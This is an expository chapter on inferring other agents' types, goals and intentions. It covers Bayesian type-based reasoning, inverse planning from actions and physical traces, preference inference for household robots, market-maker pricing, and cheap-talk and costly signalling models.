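Suppose the players start with a and B. The column player would rather play C against a, so it switches. The row player keeps playing a until it has seen C often enough to prefer b. The column player then gradually learns to prefer A, and the players continue around the table in this way. If players keep their current action when two actions are tied, they play a and C for 3 rounds, b and C for 9, b and A for 24, and c and A for 63. The runs get longer because each player needs enough new evidence to outweigh what it has already seen. When the column player first switches to A, it has played C in 12 of 13 rounds, and the row player needs to see A 24 times before it responds.

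In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and gets an average payoff of 1. The cycle never approaches those frequencies, although it gives a higher average payoff of 1.5 across the two players. The forecasts go wrong because each player treats the other's strategy as fixed, when the other is responding to that player's actions.

### Weighing candidate strategies

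An observer that starts counting actions from zero with each new partner may make several losing deals before it has enough data to predict the partner well. If it has met many partners before, it can start with a short list of the strategies they used and work out which one the new partner seems to be following. In this method, called type-based reasoning, each type is a complete strategy that gives the probability of every action after every possible history. The list may come from an expert, data on earlier partners, or a program that generates strategies for the game.

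Suppose the observer lists two types of partner. A reliable partner honours each deal with probability 0.9, and an opportunist with probability 0.5. The observer considers them equally likely at first and assumes that opportunists don't temporarily behave better to build a good record. Each honoured deal multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each broken deal divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5.

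After five honoured deals, the odds are 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, so the probability that the partner is reliable is 0.95. The observer then forecasts the next deal by weighting each type's behaviour by its probability:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88

Dealing is worth 6 × 0.88 − 4, or about 1.28, so the observer deals. The table continues the example with a run of cheating.

| Record | Probability of reliable | Chance that the next deal is honoured | Value of dealing |
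|---|---|---|---|
| No deals yet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Five honoured | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| Then one cheat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Then a second | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Then a third | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.68 |

After the second cheat, the partner is more likely to be an opportunist than reliable. The observer would refuse to deal if it responded only to this most likely type. But because it doesn't know which type it faces, it weights its forecast across all the types, and the result of 0.672 is still just above the 2/3 needed to deal.

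Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy extended this calculation to decisions with later consequences in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). They named their method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, after Harsanyi's types and Richard Bellman's rule for planning, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. For each of its own actions, the observer considers every type and every action that type might take:

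value of own action a = sum over types of P(type | record) × [sum over the agent's actions b of P(b | type, record) × Q(a, b)]

Q(a, b) is the observer's immediate payoff when it plays a and the agent plays b, plus the discounted value of its best action in the next period. To compute that future value, the observer adds a and b to the record and updates its probabilities again.

This lets us compare the expected loss from a deal with the value of what the observer may learn from it. Suppose the prior probability that the partner is reliable is 0.4. The chance that it honours the deal is then 0.66, and the deal's expected value is −0.04. If the partner honours it, the probability that the partner is reliable rises to 0.55 and the next deal is worth 0.31. If the partner cheats, the observer stays out next time and gets 0. The first deal therefore adds 0.66 × 0.31, or about 0.20, to the observer's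 expected payoff in the next period, which far exceeds the expected loss of 0.04. Over two periods, the deal is worth making unless the observer discounts the future very heavily.

With many actions and many periods, the number of possible futures grows exponentially, so a program that uses HBA usually has to look only a fixed number of periods ahead or evaluate a random sample of futures.

### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

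Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed when this kind of learning must succeed. They studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose best responses to them. In a two-player version from 1991, Kalai and Lehrer call the condition a grain of truth, meaning each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. Under this condition, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their strategies come to form an equilibrium of the repeated game. The 1993 theorem has a somewhat weaker condition, that a player never gives probability zero to something that has a positive probability of happening.

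A grain of truth is enough for good forecasts because it limits how far the observer's probability for the record can fall below the true one. If the true strategy has prior probability w, the observer gives the whole record at least w times its true probability. In the example above, a reliable partner honours five deals in a row with probability 0.59. The observer's mixture gives this a probability of 0.31, which is more than half of 0.59. The same limit applies after five thousand deals. If the observer's forecasts stayed clearly worse than the true strategy's, the ratio of the observer's probability to the true one would eventually fall below w, which is impossible. The forecasts can stay poor for longer if w is small.

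For an observer that only wants to predict one agent, the result about forecasts matters more than the result about equilibrium, because the agent may not be learning or choosing best responses. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proves that forecasts also become accurate under HBA if the agent keeps one type throughout and the observer gave that type a positive prior probability. For any chosen percentage, there is a point after which the observer's probability for every possible future is within that percentage of the true probability.

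The theorem covers only the histories that the players' own strategies can produce. One of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, put in terms of the dealing game, has two types of partner that both honour as long as the observer keeps dealing. If the observer ever stays out, one type has a 10 per cent chance of cheating forever afterwards and the other a 50 per cent chance. An observer that always deals will forecast both types perfectly but never learn which one it has. If it stays out once and the partner starts to cheat, the odds move to 5 to 1 for the second type. Later cheating adds no information, because by then both types would behave the same way.

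An observer that has correctly predicted all of a partner's past actions may still not know whether it can safely skip a deal. It also may not know what the partner wants, because partners with different beliefs and wants can act in the same way.

### Identifying strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) tested type-based reasoning on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 60 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 0. The data came from 12 games between two people and 12 between a person and S#, a program that learns to cooperate with its partner. Each game lasted 51 rounds, and the players could send each other non-binding messages before each round.

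S# contains several strategies, called experts, and switches between them during a game. Mathema and colleagues used the experts' internal states as their candidate set. They used the program's design to work out how likely each state was to produce each message and action, and how likely S# was to move from one state to another. They then updated the probability of every state after each round.

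The method identified about 88 per cent of S#'s plans, but there were only two possible labels, leader and follower. A leader proposes how to play and punishes a partner that doesn't comply, while a follower goes along with the proposal it expects. Always guessing the more common label would be right at least half the time. The candidate set was also built to include the true strategies, so the experiment showed that Bayes' rule could pick out a strategy already on the list, but a stranger's strategy may not be on it.

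The forecasts of people's actions are more informative, because people were not running S#. The method predicted 88 per cent of their actions, about the same as for S# (89 per cent). However, the rule that each player copies their partner's last move did nearly as well. Half of the 48 players had taken the same action in more than three-quarters of their rounds, which made them easy to predict. When Mathema and colleagues looked only at games with more varied actions, their method did significantly better than the fixed rules.

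Dishonest messages lowered the accuracy. For people whose actions differed from their announcements about half the time, the method predicted 68 per cent of actions correctly with the messages and 71 per cent without them. Mathema and colleagues also used the method to infer the players' goals, though they had no way to check the results for people. The result for every player was the goal of maximising their own payoff, but it could hardly have been anything else, because every expert that S# used in this game had that goal.

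### Learning the candidates from data

When nobody can write out the other agent's possible strategies, a neural network can learn to summarise them from past games. The designer still has to decide what the summary should help to predict. Earlier systems used a single target fixed in advance, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that the best target depends on the game. In rock, paper, scissors, a player only needs to predict the opponent's next action, while a chess player also needs to anticipate positions several moves ahead.

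The MIX system has four networks that learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently sees, the future state of the game, and the observer's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each network's summary, and the observer uses the weighted result to choose its action. The system can compare its predictions with the opponent's actual actions and observations during training, but during play it uses only what the observer sees and does.

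The weights differed between games. In a simplified form of poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, the parts that predict the opponent's observations and future states mattered most. In two of the four games, the part that predicts the observer's own rewards mattered most. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also tested in three games whether the summaries distinguish between opponents. In all three, a simple classifier identified the observer's opponent from a summary with accuracy well above chance.

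These summaries replace the list of types, but they depend just as much on the opponents used to build them. MIX generally performed worse against opponents that were not in its training. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also assume that each opponent's strategy stays fixed, and leave opponents that evolve between encounters to future work.

### Agents that change

A good record can make an observer slow to notice a change. Suppose a partner honours 50 deals and then, under new management, cheats on every one. An observer that uses fictitious play stops dealing only when the share of honoured deals falls below 2/3, which takes 26 cheats. An observer with the two types above still needs 19, because the first 50 deals have raised the odds that the partner is reliable to several trillion to one.

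Candidate strategies that allow no mistakes cause a worse problem. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that switches at random between two types, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. Once the observer has seen both actions, each type has a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. They therefore examine a rule that adds the probabilities each type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. With this rule, the observer in the example correctly learns how often the agent uses each type.

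Adding works less well if the types overlap. If the partner really is reliable, the reliable type assigns an average probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to the partner's actions, and the opportunist type assigns 0.5. The observer's probability that the partner is reliable would settle at 0.82/1.32, or 62 per cent, however long the record grew. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding is sure to give the right answer if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and never randomise, but few real partners are so easy to tell apart.

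A simpler remedy is to give older actions less weight. Albrecht and Stone cite a poker program that does this. If each deal reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the observer stops after 4 cheats instead of 26. But the estimate then rests on roughly the last ten deals. For a partner that steadily honours 80 per cent of deals, it is typically off by about 9 percentage points. Bad luck will sometimes push it below 2/3, and the observer will then drop a good partner.

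The observer can also keep the full record until there is evidence of a change. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who regularly test their hypothesis about the opponent against its recent actions and adopt a new one if the test fails. For example, the observer might stop treating a partner as reliable if the partner cheats in at least 4 of 10 deals. A partner that honours 90 per cent of deals would fail this test about 1 per cent of the time, while one that has dropped to 50 per cent would fail 83 per cent of the time. Even a reliable partner will eventually fail if the observer repeats the test often enough, and after any failure the observer must still decide what to believe next.

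A third possibility is to include the chance of a switch in the model, as Mathema and colleagues did for S#'s experts. Suppose the observer allows a 5 per cent chance in each period that a reliable partner has become an opportunist, or the reverse. Its confidence that the partner is reliable then levels off at about 94 per cent, however many deals go well. Even after a long run of honoured deals, the observer stops dealing once it has been cheated twice. While it makes no deals, its belief moves back towards even odds, because the partner may have changed again, and after ten periods it is willing to try another deal.

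These methods treat a change as something that happens to the agent. If the agent is learning, the observer may be able to predict the change or cause it. An agent's type can be a learning rule as well as a fixed habit, because a type's actions may depend on the whole history. Suppose a partner gains 2 by cheating and would lose 6 in future income if the observer cut it off. It has seen the observer cut off 3 of the last 10 partners that cheated, so it expects to lose 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 by cheating. This is less than the gain of 2, so it plans to cheat. If it then sees the observer cut off another partner for cheating, its estimate rises to 4/11 and its expected loss to about 2.2, so it honours the agreement. An observer that knows how this partner learns can predict the switch and take it into account when deciding how to treat that other partner.

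Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues describe similar earlier programs. Some account for how their own changes of strategy will affect what the other agent learns, and another tries to predict the opponent's strategy in their next encounter. All of this is harder when the agent is also modelling the observer, since each then has to predict a strategy that depends on the other's predictions. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) shows that in some very simple games where the players lack some information about each other, they almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

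## Inferring goals from side effects

An observer may have no record of an unknown agent to consult, and the agent may have gone before the observer arrived. Its actions may still have had side effects, or traces, which are changes the agent made for its own purposes and not to inform anyone. In the dealing game, one partner had already bought the materials for the job because it needed them, and this was evidence that it was steady.

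An agent may have good reason to lie about its plans, but it has no reason to falsify its traces if it doesn't expect anyone to look at them. Traces also often show how much effort the agent was willing to make. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor doesn't need to be told not to knock it down, because whoever built it probably wouldn't have made the effort without caring about it.

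An observer who infers an agent's goal from a trace has to work out what the agent did and why. The agent's reasons are easier to study when the observer can see it act.

### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and looks for an efficient way to reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by working backwards from actions to the goal that would make those actions efficient. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal, given the actions and the surroundings, with likelihoods from the softmax rule. Each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so short routes are more probable than detours.

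The surroundings matter because they determine which routes the agent passed up. Suppose an agent walks around a wall and could be heading for A or B. If the wall is solid, the detour reveals little. But if the wall has a gap that shortens the trip to B by two steps and leaves the trip to A no shorter, an agent with η = 1 would ignore the gap only 12 per cent of the time when going to B, compared with 50 per cent when going to A. If the goals were equally likely at first, the detour raises the probability of A to 0.81. For a much noisier agent, with η = 0.25, it raises the probability only to 0.57.

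Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely each goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between the average ratings and the predictions of several models.

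| Model of the agent | Ratings during the movement | Ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both experiments, but the rule in the last row, which uses only the latest movement, did almost as well. The models agreed on most animations because the goal was fairly obvious. They differed when the latest movement fitted two goals but the earlier path favoured one. For example, after an agent walked past a gap that led towards B, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule gave them about equal ratings.

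These correlations measure how well a model predicts people's judgments, not how often people are right about real agents, since the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

### Reconstructing an unseen path

Often the observer sees only what the agent left behind. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, extended inverse planning to a room that is empty except for a pile of biscuit crumbs. The observer doesn't know which path the agent took, so it has to consider all of them:

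P(scene | goal) = sum over paths of P(scene | path) × P(path | goal)

P(path | goal) comes from planning, as before. P(scene | path) requires a model of how traces arise. Lopez-Brau and colleagues assumed that the agent drops one pile of crumbs and is equally likely to drop it anywhere along its path. A path of length n therefore produces the scene with probability 1/n if it crosses the cell with the crumbs, and zero otherwise.

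Suppose A is 5 steps from the door, and every efficient path to it crosses the cell with the crumbs. B is 6 steps away, and one of three equally likely efficient paths to it crosses that cell. Ignoring inefficient paths, the likelihoods are

P(scene | A) = 1 × 1/5 = 1/5

P(scene | B) = 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18

If both goals were equally likely at first, the probability of A is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/18), or about 0.78. The routes alone would give 0.75. The rest comes from the difference in length, because the crumbs could have fallen in more places on a longer path. If three times as many people visit B as A, the probability of A drops to 0.55.

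When a room has several doors, the observer can repeat the calculation for every pair of door and goal. Sometimes the observer can tell from the crumbs which door the agent came through but not which of two goals it had, or can tell the goal but not the door.

In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online looked at 23 such rooms, each a 7-by-7 grid with goals in three corners. They used sliders to rate how likely each goal was and, in rooms with more than one door, how likely each entrance was. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. People were also unsure in the rooms where the model's inferences were uncertain. Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed the model's parameters before collecting data, so they could not have tuned it to fit the ratings.

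They also tested whether people were simply judging by surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal and the number of doors. A statistical model predicted the goal ratings from these features. Although it was trained on people's ratings of the other rooms, its correlation with their judgments was only 0.49. However, its training covered only which goal people rated highest in each room, not how confident they were. A better rule of thumb might match people's judgments more closely, as the rule based on the latest movement did in Baker and colleagues' study.

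The instructions told participants that agents were equally likely to use any door and went directly to one goal, which are also the model's assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason backwards from a trace when they know how the agents behave, but an observer facing an unknown agent has to supply those assumptions itself.

In the second experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the agent had taken in each of the 23 rooms. On average, these paths were about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under a baseline in which the agent wandered at random without doubling back. But a wandering agent rarely walks straight to a goal, so almost any sensible model would beat this baseline. The places where the paths began and ended are better evidence. Although each person drew only one path per room, the proportions of paths using each door and reaching each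 goal correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. When the raters were split between two goals, the drawn paths tended to split similarly.

In the third experiment, 40 people saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one person or two had been there. One person is a good explanation if an efficient path crosses both piles; otherwise there were probably two. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.76 with the model, compared with 0.19 for a rival based on surface features. The 0.76 estimate is imprecise because there were so few rooms (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 0.91). People departed most from the model when the right answer was "probably one" or "probably two", which requires weighing the single paths that fit the crumbs against the pairs of paths that fit.

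### Was anyone there?

The people in these experiments knew that somebody had been in the room, but outside the laboratory an observer must first decide whether there was an agent at all. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews research on how people do this. Even infants associate creating order with an agent. Small mistakes are another clue, since people's hands slip and their attention wanders. In visual search tasks, people find a block tower with slight, humanlike errors faster than a perfectly aligned one.

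Order is good evidence of an agent only if nature rarely produces it. Suppose people arranging a dozen stones make a neat line 1 time in 50, while stones on flat ground form one by themselves 1 time in 10,000. Finding a neat line on flat ground then multiplies the odds that a person placed the stones by 200. At the foot of a slope, where stones roll into a ditch, they might form a line by themselves 1 time in 5, so finding one there would divide the odds by 10.

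Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people make this adjustment. When a natural force such as gravity could have created the order, people's tendency to infer an agent can disappear or even reverse. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, modelled the judgment with a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects fall and collide. Their model estimates how likely a scene is to arise naturally and infers an agent when this is unlikely. They found that people's judgments depend on how a scene could have come about as well as on how it looks.

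An observer that doesn't know about a natural cause underestimates its likelihood and infers an agent where there is none. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people tend to make this mistake and may attribute what they can't explain to a supernatural agent.

The absence of a trace can also be evidence. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably scatter some grains, but lifting one that covers a few large stones may leave no trace. Suppose lifting the cup of rice leaves grains 9 times in 10. If the table is clean, the odds that nobody lifted the cup rise by a factor of 10. With the stones, a clean table doesn't change the odds. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that children already reason this way and consider how hard the evidence would be to conceal.

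The observer has to combine an understanding of agents with an understanding of objects. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators and understand each other well. Yet when they come across a python's distinctive track, they don't infer that the snake is in a nearby bush, even if they have seen a python make such a track before. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that event reconstruction may require an ability to connect physical and social reasoning that the monkeys lack.

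### What traces reveal besides goals

An agent's traces can also show what it knew. If someone has left one drawer of a dresser open, they probably knew where to look, while a row of open drawers suggests a search. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which young children drew such conclusions from still pictures. The crumb model can't infer what an agent knew, because it assumes the agent knows the room perfectly.

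Traces can also reveal contact between agents. Two people who build toy railways with the same efficient layout may have found it independently, but if both include the same pointless bend, one probably copied the other. Suppose half of builders would choose the efficient layout without copying, and 1 in 100 would choose the bend. If copying always reproduces the original, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 2 for the efficient layout and by 100 for the bend.

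Other people's reactions can also serve as evidence. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues describe a group of students who fail an assignment. If one student blames George more than Amanda, a listener can infer that George probably made less effort. The listener uses a model of how people assign blame instead of a model of how crumbs fall. In one experiment, participants learned how much praise someone received for fetching a coffee and inferred which route that person had taken. The researchers' models predicted such inferences accurately, though Davis and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on shortcuts.

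### Preferences in the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies the same reasoning to household robots. People who give a robot instructions rarely list everything it should avoid. In the paper's example, Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door, and the shortest route goes through a vase. She hasn't mentioned the vase, but she has been walking around the room herself and it is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

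In a simplified version, suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a one-in-three chance of knocking it over on each crossing, so it would have survived all ten with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. If she did care, it would certainly have survived. Seeing the vase intact should therefore multiply the robot's odds that she cares about it by about 58. After a single crossing, it would multiply them by only 1.5.

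Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state. It assumes that Alice chose her actions by the softmax rule, and looks for the preferences that make the present state most probable. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of these preferences and its instructions.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" tested an algorithm that infers what a person, Alice, wants from the state she has left her surroundings in. The tests took place in small grid worlds. The robot went around a vase, and when it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it picked more without being told to. In another room, a toy train ran along a track. A robot designed to avoid changing anything stepped on the train at once, because breaking it was the only way to keep it where it was. The new algorithm learned that Alice didn't care where the train was but wanted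 it unbroken.

The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase, concluded that she probably cared about it, and left it intact. In this case the robot did better with less information, but only because it mistook the intact vase for evidence that she cared.

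The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preference could explain what it sees. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she cares about her tasks. For example, it would infer that someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps didn't want apples very much.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) put this idea into a more general framework, in which the robot can treat the present state as if people had chosen it from all the states they could have brought about. If a carpet beside a paved path shows no footprints, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

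Considering every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to step backwards from the observed state, producing a sample of plausible pasts. They tried this on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot, which included joint speeds, of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over.

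Reconstructing the past did not always improve results. A simpler program only tried to keep the body close to its state in the snapshot. When the task was to run backwards, it scored about 12,400 from one snapshot, compared with 5,700 for the full method and 13,400 for a program trained directly on the task. But when the task was to balance a pole, the simpler program scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full method 303. A snapshot of a running body shows most of what the task requires, but a snapshot of a balanced pole does not show what keeps it up. Lindner and colleagues also found it hard to train networks that accurately step backwards in time.

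### Trades as traces

Economists had studied a similar problem in financial markets much earlier. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom analysed a market maker, a dealer who posts one price for buying an asset and another for selling it. The market maker can't tell traders who know what the asset is worth from those who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. An informed trader buys to make money, but the purchase also reveals something about what the asset is worth.

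Suppose the asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal chance, and 20 per cent of traders know which. Informed traders buy if it is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 0. The others buy or sell with equal probability. If the asset is worth 100, a trader buys with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and a trader buys it with probability 0.6 if it is worth 100 and 0.4 if it is worth 0, and otherwise sells. By Bayes' rule, after a purchase there is a 60 per cent chance that the asset is worth 100, so its expected value is 60. After a sale, its expected value is 40. Competition between market makers removes any expected profit, so the market maker sells at 60 and buys at 40.

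At these prices, the market maker's gains from uninformed traders exactly cover its losses to informed ones. It loses 40 to the one buyer in five who is informed. The other four each pay 60 for an asset worth 50 on average, so it earns 10 from each.

Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. The table shows the prices after a run of purchases.

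| Purchases so far | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 69 | 50 |
| 2 | 77 | 60 |
| 3 | 84 | 69 |

The price approaches the true value even though the market maker never identifies an informed trader. However, the market maker must know roughly what share of traders are informed. If the share were really 40 per cent, the asset would be worth 70 on average after a first purchase and 30 after a first sale, so a market maker that still sold at 60 and bought at 40 would lose an average of 10 on every trade.

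### When traces mislead

A side effect may have several possible explanations. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a battery had disappeared from the room and the toy train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. Observing more rooms of the same kind would not have shown which explanation was right. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room may be messy because he likes it that way or because he is too busy to clean it.

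The observer can also overlook a cause that affects every type of agent. The early purchase of materials justified a deal because steady partners were three times as likely as opportunists to buy early. But suppose the supplier was holding a sale, so that 80 per cent of steady partners and 70 per cent of opportunists bought early. The purchase would then raise the probability that the partner is steady only from 0.50 to 0.53, and the observer should decline the deal.

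Two traces may come from the same act. An observer that finds both the materials and their invoice learns nothing new from the invoice. If the observer starts at even odds and treats the two as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 3 twice and becomes 90 per cent confident when it should be 75 per cent.

Conclusions also depend on how traces are assumed to arise. In the room with the crumbs, A had a probability of 0.78 on the assumption that everyone drops crumbs somewhere. Suppose instead that B is the biscuit cupboard. Visitors to A carry food 1 time in 10, and visitors to B walk back with a biscuit 9 times in 10. The likelihoods become 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50 for A and 9/10 × 1/18 = 1/20 for B. With the same crumbs and routes, the probability of A falls to 0.29.

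When several agents share a space, its state may not reflect what any one of them wants. Lindner and colleagues point out that their method assumes a single agent shaped the environment, whereas people limit one another's choices. A state can also suit people without anyone having worked for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people want but did nothing to create. An algorithm that looks for the results of human effort would miss this preference.

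An agent that knows what the observer looks for may plant a trace. An opportunist gets a payoff of 5 if the observer deals and 1 if the observer stays out, so it would give up as much as 4 to borrow materials and leave them in view. If opportunists did this as often as steady partners bought their own materials, seeing materials would not help the observer tell the two apart.

Leaving a false trace can lose an agent more than it gains. Suppose a trader knows that an asset is worth 100 but first sells one unit, to make the market maker think the asset is worth less. The trader gets 40 for the unit and so loses 60. If the trader then buys one unit at a time and nobody else trades, it pays 50, 60, 69 and so on, instead of 60, 69, 77 and so on. The total saving is always less than 50, however many units the trader buys, so it never makes up for the loss.

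People also leave objects for others to find without meaning to deceive. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention small belongings people put on a seat to show it is taken. Anyone could move a scarf, so it keeps the seat free only because others realise that somebody put it there on purpose. An observer that took the scarf for lost property would mistake a message for a side effect.

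## Reading an agent's deliberate signals

A scarf left on a seat reserves it because people understand what it means, but anyone can leave a scarf, make a promise or send a friendly diplomatic note. An agent that means harm has good reason to send friendly messages, so the observer has to decide how much to change its beliefs in response to each one.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided the evidence that states have about each other into signals and indices. A signal, in his sense, has meaning only because both sides share an understanding of it, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest state can. An index is linked to the agent's real capacities or aims, so an agent without them would find it hard to produce. A shipyard's promise to deliver in spring is a signal, and a half-built hull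 in its dock is an index. Economists use "signal" more broadly, for any act an agent chooses in order to change the observer's belief, including acts that a deceiver would not find worthwhile.

An index is only as good as the observer's theory of what causes it. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) argues that policymakers often interpret evidence through their own theories of this kind. In one example, some officials believe that governments start wars abroad to distract from trouble at home. They therefore treat riots in a rival country as an index of aggression, and the rival is unlikely to stage riots to mislead them. Officials who reject the theory don't see the riots as evidence of aggression.

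### What free talk can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it commits nobody to anything. In the dealing game, steady partners and opportunists both want the observer to deal, so both will promise to honour the deal, and the promise should not change the observer's odds that the agent is a steady partner. By contrast, when a native and a tourist want to meet in New York, neither gains by misleading the other, so one phone call is enough to arrange it.

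Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the cases in between in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a supplier knows how many units it can deliver, while the observer knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The observer wants to order exactly what the supplier can deliver, but the supplier wants an order 10 units larger. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wanted.

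The observer can't rely on exact figures, because if it took them at face value, every supplier would add 10 to its own. But it can rely on a supplier to say whether its capacity is above or below 30. The observer then orders the average of the reported range, either 15 or 65. A supplier that can deliver exactly 30 wants an order of 40, which is 25 away from both. A supplier with less capacity prefers 15 and one with more prefers 65, so neither gains by lying.

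If the supplier wanted only 5 extra units, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, talk would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved, under fairly general conditions, that free talk can convey more as the two sides' interests move closer together, but can't convey everything unless those interests are the same. These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the observer ignores the supplier's messages.

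### When a cost separates the types

An agent can convey more with a signal that takes effort or money to send. The economist Michael Spence showed how in a 1973 model of the job market. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find education less of a burden. Able applicants can therefore prove their ability by staying in education longer, even if they learn nothing useful.

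Suppose the observer's trust is worth 10 to any agent, and each unit of a signal costs a benign type 1 and a hostile type 4. The observer trusts only agents that send at least s units. The hostile type has no reason to send them if

4s ≥ 10, or s ≥ 2.5

and the benign type is willing to send them if

s ≤ 10

Only amounts from 2.5 to 10 separate the types. If the observer asks for 2 units, both types send them, and if it asks for 11, neither does. In both cases the observer's odds don't change. If each unit cost both types 4, both would send up to 2.5 units and no more. A costly signal therefore gives the observer no information if its cost and benefit are the same for every type.

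Real agents don't calculate so precisely. In the table, both types choose by the softmax rule with η = 0.5, each expects the signal to win the observer's trust, and the observer starts from even odds.

| Units required | Benign type sends | Hostile type sends | Probability of benign if sent | Probability of benign if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 97% | 27% | 0.78 | 0.04 |
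| 5 | 92% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 62% | under 0.1% | over 0.99 | 0.27 |

Raising the requirement for a signal makes it more convincing, but above some point many benign agents stop sending it, so silence becomes less informative.

Trust may also be worth more to one type than to the other. In a single deal, it is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to a partner that will cheat and only 3 − 1 = 2 to one that will honour, so the cheat is willing to pay more for a signal. If the observer keeps dealing until the partner cheats, the honouring partner may be willing to pay more. A patient partner with d = 0.8 then earns 15 by honouring, compared with 5 if the observer never deals, so trust is worth 10 to it. An impatient partner with d = 0.4 cheats at once and gains only 4 from trust. A showroom with the same price for both, between 4 and 10, would separate them because only the patient partner would gain by paying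 for it.

### Paying now or paying later

Political scientists have applied this reasoning to threats and promises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by spending money upfront that they cannot recover whatever happens, for example on mobilising troops. They can also tie their own hands by creating a cost that they will incur only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is an audience cost, the public's anger at a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces the idea of tied hands to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s on how the United States could make its threats of war credible.

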